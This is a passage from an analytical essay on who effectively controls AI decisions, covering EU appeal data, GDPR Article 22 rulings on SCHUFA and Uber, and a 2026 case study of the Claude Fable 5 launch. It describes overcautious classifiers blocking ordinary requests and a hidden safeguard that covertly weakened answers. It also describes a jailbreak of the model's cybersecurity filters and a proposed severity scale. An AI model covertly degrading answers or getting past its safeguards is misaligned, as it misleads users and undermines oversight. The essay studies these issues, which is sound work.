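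OpenAI discloses less. Under its *Transparency & content moderation*, the company "may notify" a user of the reasons for a penalty, and the user can appeal by email or through customer support. OpenAI may then reassess the decision, and promises to reverse it if the appeal succeeds. *Trust & transparency* gives exact counts of government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no total for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI publishes separate spreadsheets for the European Union, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, these count some warnings as suspensions, so they don't show exactly how many people lost access.

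### Review from outside the company

Social media offers a comparison, because the EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge platforms' moderation decisions. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. That is almost three times Anthropic's latest reversal rate, but most of those disputes are of a different kind. Maynard's blog analysis of the platforms' own reports for late 2025, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found reversal rates from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. A low rate could mean that a company makes few mistakes or that it seldom admits them.

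Platforms lose more often when an outside body decides. Maynard counts 7,770 such decisions in the same six months, of which 85.5% went against the platform. Users who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most, so the figure doesn't show that platforms are usually wrong.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company for evidence. The Appeals Centre, which settles disputes over suspended accounts in Europe, reports that platforms fail to provide the content needed for an independent review in the vast majority of these cases (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It can still rule against a platform, but without the evidence it can't tell whether the suspension was justified. For a similar review, an AI company would have to hand over private conversations and perhaps details of its classifiers, and it has stronger reasons to withhold these than a platform has to withhold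 a public post.

OpenAI is closer to routine outside audits than it was a year ago. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties include independent audits and access to data for approved researchers, starting in January 2027. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and how far the duties extend to ordinary chats remains unsettled. An auditor who examined only search could leave most of ChatGPT's blocks and bans unreviewed.

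## How courts decide whether a score or filter is the real decision

Anyone reviewing a ban or refusal needs to know who made the decision, which can be unclear when software recommends it and a person approves it. European courts have faced this problem in cases about loans and ride-hailing drivers. To determine whether the software effectively made the decision, they examine how heavily the person with formal authority relies on it.

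### A rule with an apparent loophole

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

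Article 22 allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. People can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it.

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from the Irish Data Protection Commission, explains that processing is automated when it happens without human intervention. A company might therefore pay someone to click "confirm" on each of the software's outputs and argue that Article 22 no longer applies. The EU's highest court closed part of this loophole by treating the software's output as a decision in its own right,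 and a Dutch appeal court closed another part by requiring human review to be more than a formality.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which use the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but refused, citing trade secrecy, to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

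The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that it does.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third condition, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". A score that plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit is therefore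 a decision, even though the bank formally makes the final one.

The CJEU supported this reading by pointing out that a narrower one would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's calculation would be mere preparation, outside the restrictions in Article 22. OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, and she couldn't get one from the bank, because a bank generally doesn't have that information. The bank is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who approves whatever the subordinate recommends.

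A low score from SCHUFA works much like a veto, because SCHUFA can't grant anyone a loan but a low score nearly always prevents one. The finding was only about low scores, so banks may have much more discretion over applicants with good ones. If each bank sets its own cut-off for what counts as too low, it shares control with SCHUFA, just as whoever sets a classifier's threshold shares control with the classifier's designers. The judgment is compatible with this, because the court treated the score as a decision but didn't hold that it was the only one.

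The result depends heavily on how lenders behave. The CJEU took its description of that behavior from the Wiesbaden court and didn't investigate it independently, as the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The CJEU also didn't say what percentage of refusals would count as drawing "strongly" on a score. If a court found that lenders often approved applicants with low scores, it could reach the opposite result.

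### Symbolic review in Amsterdam

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that its software only raised a suspicion, which a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq's summary, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

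The appeal court reversed that finding, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Uber had not shown that its team's work in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, notes that nobody at Uber had personal contact with the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber hadn't made the reviewers' qualifications clear either, according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

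The first court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure could change an outcome. Asking Uber for this evidence is reasonable because only Uber has the records. The ruling establishes only that Uber failed to demonstrate a real review, not that the reviewers approved everything the software flagged.

The drivers won a right to information, with one exception. Metikoš's Dutch commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), explains that Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the general weight of each. Trade secrecy didn't justify withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply.

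Metikoš also criticises the appeal court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions. If a human reviewer makes a real decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it, the person affected can't use this right to find out how the algorithm works. The Dutch reading treats every decision as either solely automated or outside the rule, even though an algorithm's influence can vary by degree. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020.

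### A fine for Uber and a proposed rewrite

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of these. The list doesn't include permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber had told the Amsterdam courts involved its staff. The fine therefore adds little guidance on how much human review is enough.

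The practices took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that Uber's policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's draft guidance from March 2025 requires human assessors to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. Earlier European guidance, which Metikoš cites, also requires them to be competent to change the decision.

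Other cases have followed the SCHUFA judgment. PPC Land mentions an Austrian decision of September 2025 that found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22, and a German court order two months later that required SCHUFA to explain individual scores. A Dutch collective action listed in Rechtspraak's court register, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, would extend the rule to smaller, more frequent decisions. The claimant alleges that Uber's software breaches Article 22 when it sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

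Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could also leave a decision to software even if a human could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing text still applies in the EU, but the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

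The Commission's version would make more automated decisions lawful, but courts would probably still need a way to tell whether a person or the software made a particular decision.

### What the AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the same problem at the design stage by requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

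These requirements cover much of what the Amsterdam court found missing, but they mostly concern what an overseer is able to do, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on what banks actually do with a low score. An overseer with the training, the information and a working override may still approve everything. In Anthropic's study, testers could refuse any command but stopped only about one in seven of the dangerous ones. Proof that an overseer can intervene is therefore weak evidence of effective control without evidence that they do so when they should.

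Article 14 also applies only to the uses the Act lists as high-risk. These include credit scoring and decisions to dismiss workers, but not the ordinary safety filters around a chatbot. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes a compromise reached in May 2026 that delays the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

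### A moderator who confirms a classifier's bans

Together, the SCHUFA and Amsterdam rulings suggest a practical way to tell who decides, which is to check how often, and on what grounds, the later decider departs from the earlier output. Neither court put it in these words, but "how often" reflects the CJEU's "almost all cases", and "on what grounds" reflects the Amsterdam court's search for reviews that could have changed the outcome.

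Suppose an AI company's classifier flags 1,000 accounts in a month, and a moderator must approve each ban. The moderator confirms 990 and releases ten. Like the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users, this figure could reflect either careful review or rubber-stamping. If the classifier is right about 99% of the accounts it flags, a careful moderator would also confirm about 990. If only one flag in seven is right, as in the earlier filter example, the moderator has approved about 850 mistaken bans.

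The ten releases are more informative. The moderator may have read the conversations and found that the ten users were writing crime novels. Or all ten may have been large customers who had complained to the sales team, in which case the moderator overrode the classifier for reasons unrelated to whether it was right. What the moderator can see also matters, because someone who sees only a risk score and a category has almost no grounds to disagree.

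The company could test this by adding 50 accounts that a separate panel had already cleared, presenting them to the moderator as flagged, and keeping any bans on them from taking effect. If the moderator confirms 48 of these bans, the classifier is making the decision. If the moderator clears 45 of the accounts, the review has real influence, even if the moderator still confirms 990 out of 1,000 bans each month.

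A court might not need this experiment to find the first moderator's review symbolic. The second moderator is a harder case. A flag still almost always leads to a ban, so under the SCHUFA reasoning the flag itself might be a decision. Under the Amsterdam approach, the review would probably count as meaningful and the ban as the moderator's own decision. The rulings don't settle which approach applies when both steps happen inside one company.

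High agreement can also occur because the final decision-maker shaped the recommendations. If the company trained the classifier on the moderator's past decisions, the two would agree because the classifier had learned the moderator's standards. Executives may likewise accept all of an advisory committee's recommendations because the committee, like the builder in the bargaining game, recommends only what they will tolerate. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of who decides in these cases than it is for a credit score.

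### Where the legal test stops

The Uber and SCHUFA rulings apply data protection law, which is meant to protect the person subject to a decision. AI safety also has to protect everyone else. If the company in the example has 100,000 accounts, the moderator never sees the 99,000 that the classifier didn't flag. The classifier alone decided to leave those accounts open, and some of them may be dangerous. Their owners have no reason to challenge that decision, and Article 22 gives a future victim no obvious way to do so.

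The requirement of a significant effect excludes many other decisions. Losing an Uber account costs a driver income, and a developer whose business depends on an AI model could make a similar argument about a ban. But a block on one chat request may well not count, because the user can often rephrase the request or take it to another service. A classifier could therefore make millions of small decisions that together shape what people can do with a model, even if none is significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

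Even when the rule applies, a company may be able to justify automated bans as necessary for its contract with users. It would then have to let users reach a human and contest the decision. But the original decision would still be automated, even if a user appealed after the ban. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said of Uber's deactivations that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

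## Claude Fable 5 in 2026, from classifier settings to a government order

Much more is public about Claude Fable 5 than about Uber's review team, which the Dutch courts had to judge largely from Uber's own description. Between June and August 2026, Anthropic released the model, gave up a hidden safeguard after protests, took the model offline under a government order, brought it back with a stricter classifier, and then relaxed another classifier. Different people forced or chose each change, so the case helps us compare how much influence each had over one model.

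### One model as two products

On June 9, Anthropic released two products that run on the same model weights. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and had strict classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public, so it went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. The two products differ only in their filters and in who can use them.

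Fable's visible classifiers looked for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If they found one, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Customers who built their own software on Fable had more control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the main API refused flagged requests and gave a reason, and the customer's developers decided whether to send them to a weaker model.

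According to the system card, specialists at Anthropic write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the overall risk. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Because of that doubt, the company added broad biology classifiers to Fable, which limited what doctors and biology students could ask.

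### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately drew the line between allowed and blocked requests further from the dangerous ones than its classifiers required. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a result. Fable's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

A later guide from Anthropic gives examples for cybersecurity. The classifiers should block help with ransomware and with penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. They should allow debugging and other everyday work. Other tasks, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find, fall in between. Anthropic considers these tasks low-risk and expects to allow many of them, but its classifiers still block a large fraction.

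A wide margin works like a strict threshold, but it also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless tasks in the margin. A user can therefore get past the filter without getting dangerous help, a distinction that later became central to Anthropic's dispute with the US government.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A low average can hide frequent interruptions for a few professions. If biologists and security staff accounted for 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and the classifiers interrupted all 40 and five of the other 960, the overall rate would be only 4.5%. The figure also combines correct and mistaken blocks, so it doesn't show the false positive rate.

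Users quickly complained about the safeguards. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist who asked Fable "What is protein?" was downgraded to the weaker model. The same question worked normally soon afterwards. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, security and IT workers reported that they couldn't get help with basic defensive tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

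Anthropic had expected this. It could have held Fable back until the classifiers improved, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company therefore used a wide margin to release the model sooner. Programmers who did no biology work got a better model in June, but much of the burden fell on biologists.

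Anthropic required all Fable traffic, including that of businesses, to be stored for 30 days so that it could study attacks and false alarms. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this rule, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. A large customer can thus refuse a safeguard by refusing the product, but this gives it no control over how other customers use the model.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

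Fable had a fourth safeguard, for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable answered these requests itself instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic made its answers less useful without telling the user. The methods included rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. Users could learn of the policy only from a paragraph in the 319-page system card.

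This layer changed the answer instead of blocking it, so it was not strictly a veto layer. That can be worse for the user, who could look for help elsewhere after a refusal but may build on a deliberately weakened answer.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original wording that Willison (2026) preserved. The effect on those organisations depends on their share of Fable traffic. If all the affected requests came from them, the safeguard would weaken 30% of the answers they received if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, but only 1% if they produced 3%.

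Many researchers thought the policy served Anthropic's business. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that it looked far more like a defence of the company's competitive position than a safety measure. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use its best model for frontier research (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). If faster AI development is dangerous, that research is a risk too.

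Anthropic answered that other developers might build systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company could adopt the same rule out of worry about reckless rivals or to slow its rivals down. Lambert and some of the other critics also had a stake in the outcome, since they build models themselves.

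The secrecy needed a separate defence. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower, with fewer false positives, and ready sooner. The argument has some merit, since attackers can learn from visible refusals, but saving time is a weaker reason to mislead customers than preventing a catastrophe would be.

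The policy also conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave. The constitution says that Claude should make clear where it is failing to help rather than secretly holding back. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly made the whole system do the opposite, even if the model's training had followed the constitution perfectly. A company could use similar methods to make a model favour one government or give worse answers to one political party, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

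Late on June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would from then on fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity. It also warned of more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Lambert, who had asked in his original post why Anthropic didn't use such a classifier, praised the quick change but thought the company had already damaged trust.

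The protest led to a notice for users, but Anthropic still restricted help with frontier AI development and decided which requests the restriction covered, so the commercial objection also applies to the revised policy. The protest was possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. Without that disclosure, affected users might have concluded that Fable was bad at this kind of work.

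### Amazon's report and the export order

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another subject, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard that day about the jailbreak and Jassy's concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

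The next day, the government demanded that Anthropic take Fable and Mythos down. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the company received a call at 1 p.m. that set a 90-minute deadline but gave no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on short notice, so it shut out everyone worldwide. The government set the legal scope of the restriction, but the shutdown went further because of a gap in Anthropic's account system.

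The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's source said the company had no earlier warning that the government saw a threat to national security. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both versions. Both could be partly true, since officials may have seen the Friday calls as a fair chance to act while Anthropic saw them as an ultimatum without evidence.

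A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release, and that the government hadn't objected. If so, the lack of objection before launch didn't protect Anthropic afterwards. The government could order a stop at any time, which the release board in the bargaining game can't do once a model is running.

The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada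 sued to overturn the order.

Few officials had to agree to the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary licence application involves the State, Defense and Energy departments. By using a letter, the Commerce Department could act within a day without those departments being able to block it, but nobody outside Commerce had a formal chance to question the evidence first.

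### Amazon's several roles

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if Fable failed. It also hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud service, which the shutdown affected. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Amazon among the developers of large AI models, so it also competes with Anthropic. It is therefore hard to infer a motive from Amazon's financial interests.

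Amazon's conduct doesn't settle the matter either. It informed Anthropic first, and Jassy reportedly warned about every frontier model, not just Anthropic's. But Jassy must have known that relations between Anthropic and the administration were poor. Herrera and Nolan found no clear evidence of whether he expected an export order. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the report was less of a private initiative.

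The order may not have depended on Amazon. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on June 11 and 12. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, partly because Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call". Amazon's report may have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted.

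This shows how much an overseer can depend on an interested company for information, though it does not prove that Amazon steered the government towards its own interests. Amazon had the technical staff to find the jailbreak and direct access to the Treasury secretary. A smaller company or a university researcher with the same finding would probably have sent it to Anthropic and waited for a reply.

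### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. One of the eight was Opus 4.8, which would have received the request if Fable's classifier had blocked it, so a successful block might have changed very little.

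Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but some outside experts agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who considered the output normal defensive work. According to The Decoder, more than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good.

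Administration officials judged the risk mainly by the model behind the filter. One told Axios that other companies' models didn't threaten national security because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a small hole in Fable's filter could matter more than a large one in a weaker model's, because nobody could be sure what else someone might get through it. Anthropic's comparison covers what Amazon's researchers obtained, and is weaker evidence about what a hostile government might have obtained with more time.

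Before the launch, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that testers would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and argued that recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would stop every company from releasing new models. If officials expected a filter that no jailbreak could bypass, as some press accounts suggested, no current model could have met their standard.

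The government's evidence remained hard to assess. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account. On June 18, four members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of whoever would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but found no clear basis for the suspicion.

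When the House committee asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's technical experts thought highly of safeguards that Secretary Lutnick had found insufficient. The two views are compatible if Lutnick was worried about the consequences of a rare failure, but nobody has published a CAISI assessment that would settle the question.

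### Bringing the models back

Mythos 5 returned before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable stayed offline. This would make sense if the government trusted a list of approved users more than a filter, because vetting users makes it less important that the filter catch every dangerous request.

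Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier for Fable. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would block a new technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The settlement therefore led to more interruptions for programmers, who had no part in the negotiations.

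Anthropic accepted this drawback while still maintaining that the jailbreak was minor. It may have done so because its fallback was bad, as with Romer and Rosenthal's school budgets. While the order stood, Anthropic could not sell any access to Fable. It had also filed to go public, which made a long shutdown even more awkward. But Anthropic might have fixed the jailbreak anyway. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem or paused access.

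The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again on July 1, after nearly three weeks offline. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The government kept some control over Fable after lifting the restrictions, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

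A veto can influence companies it has never been used against, as in the bargaining theories. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't voluntarily share models before release.

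### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

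An assessor scores four things and adds up the scores to get a level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

The assessor can raise the resulting level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it. This prevents a company from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one. However, a score of zero for the first item ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the other three scores would have been.

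That first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, before any other tool could, would have given attackers a great advantage. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today scores zero, because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw.

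Anthropic's test results suggest that Amazon's finding would also score zero, since eight other models could do the most worrying part of it. If Anthropic had applied the scale in June, the result would probably have supported its position. Someone who suspected that the technique could reach more dangerous abilities might have scored the finding higher. A shared scale would make it easier to see where the two sides disagreed, but it wouldn't settle who gets to choose the score.

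*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from different companies, and judge its severity. They would base that judgment on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it lasts through long tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could use it. The response could range from a simple fix to cutting off public access. Doing the tests themselves would make the agencies less dependent on the company under review, but they would need enough skilled staff.

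### Looser filters for biology

On August 7, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. In its tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons much more often. By then the fallback model was Opus 5.

The classifier is based on written rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Unlike a change of threshold, this can improve how well the classifier distinguishes harmful uses from harmless ones.

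Anthropic said that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rates for the old and new versions. So outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better accuracy and how much from Anthropic accepting more risk. The change also did little for the scientists who had most to gain, because Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic planned to serve professional researchers through separate programmes for vetted users.

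### The five questions at each stage

The five questions from the opening section have different answers at different stages.

| Stage | Who set the scope? | Who saw the evidence? | Who could stop the outcome in time? | Who could override the stop? | Who answered for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible classifiers at launch | Anthropic | Anthropic and its outside testers | The classifier, for each request | Anthropic, by giving a customer looser access | Anthropic, to its customers |
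| Hidden safeguard | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, by weakening the answer | Anthropic | Anthropic, in a public apology |
| Export order | The Commerce Department, with a wider effect because Anthropic couldn't check nationality | Government officials and Amazon; Anthropic in part | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department or a court | Officials, when Congress questioned them |
| Return in July | Anthropic and the government | Anthropic, CAISI and Amazon | The new classifier for requests, the Commerce Department for the model | The Commerce Department for the model, Anthropic for individual customers | Anthropic, to the government |
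| Biology changes in August | Anthropic | Anthropic and the experts it consulted | The classifier, for each request | Anthropic, by giving researchers special access | Anthropic, to its customers |

For most users on most days, effective control lay with the Anthropic staff who tuned the classifiers. The classifiers made by far the most decisions, but staff set their rules, making them stricter for coding in July and looser for biology in August. Within about a day, the classifiers stopped treating "What is protein?" as a suspicious question.

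Users had much less influence over what Anthropic blocked than over whether it told them. The company ended the secrecy in about a day but took two months to relax the biology filters. It had planned to relax them from the start, so it is hard to know how much the biologists' complaints contributed. Without the complaints, Anthropic might have moved more slowly or released the same classifier on the same day.

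The government had the strongest veto, since it could make Anthropic withdraw the whole model within hours. But it needed Anthropic's engineers to build a better classifier, and it had learned of the jailbreak from companies with their own interests. Its formal authority over the release was also uncertain, because Anthropic complied before any court had decided whether the order was lawful.

One company's compliance doesn't show that the government could stop every model. Anthropic and its American cloud partners controlled the servers Fable ran on, so they could switch it off for everyone. The government couldn't have a model shut off this way once people had downloaded its weights. Another company might also have gone to court or, if it could check users' nationality, kept serving Americans.

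Anthropic's history with the administration makes it even harder to generalise from this case. Earlier in 2026, the two fell out over military use of Anthropic's models, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the order, while Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real reason for it. If the same jailbreak had been found in a model from a company with better relations, the government might have quietly asked for a fix. It is also impossible to tell whether the shutdown prevented an attack, because nobody knows what people would have done with Fable in the weeks it was offline.

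## Who can stop a model release, in written rules and in sworn testimony

US officials forced Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, but no public authority in the United States or the European Union has to approve a model before it launches. The power to stop a release therefore lies almost entirely inside the company that built the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules on who may use that power. There is also evidence of how people at OpenAI used it, because the head of its safety committee and several former insiders testified under oath in a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026. Their testimony suggests that reviewers can delay a model that reaches them, but that it is harder to make sure every model reaches them.

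### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

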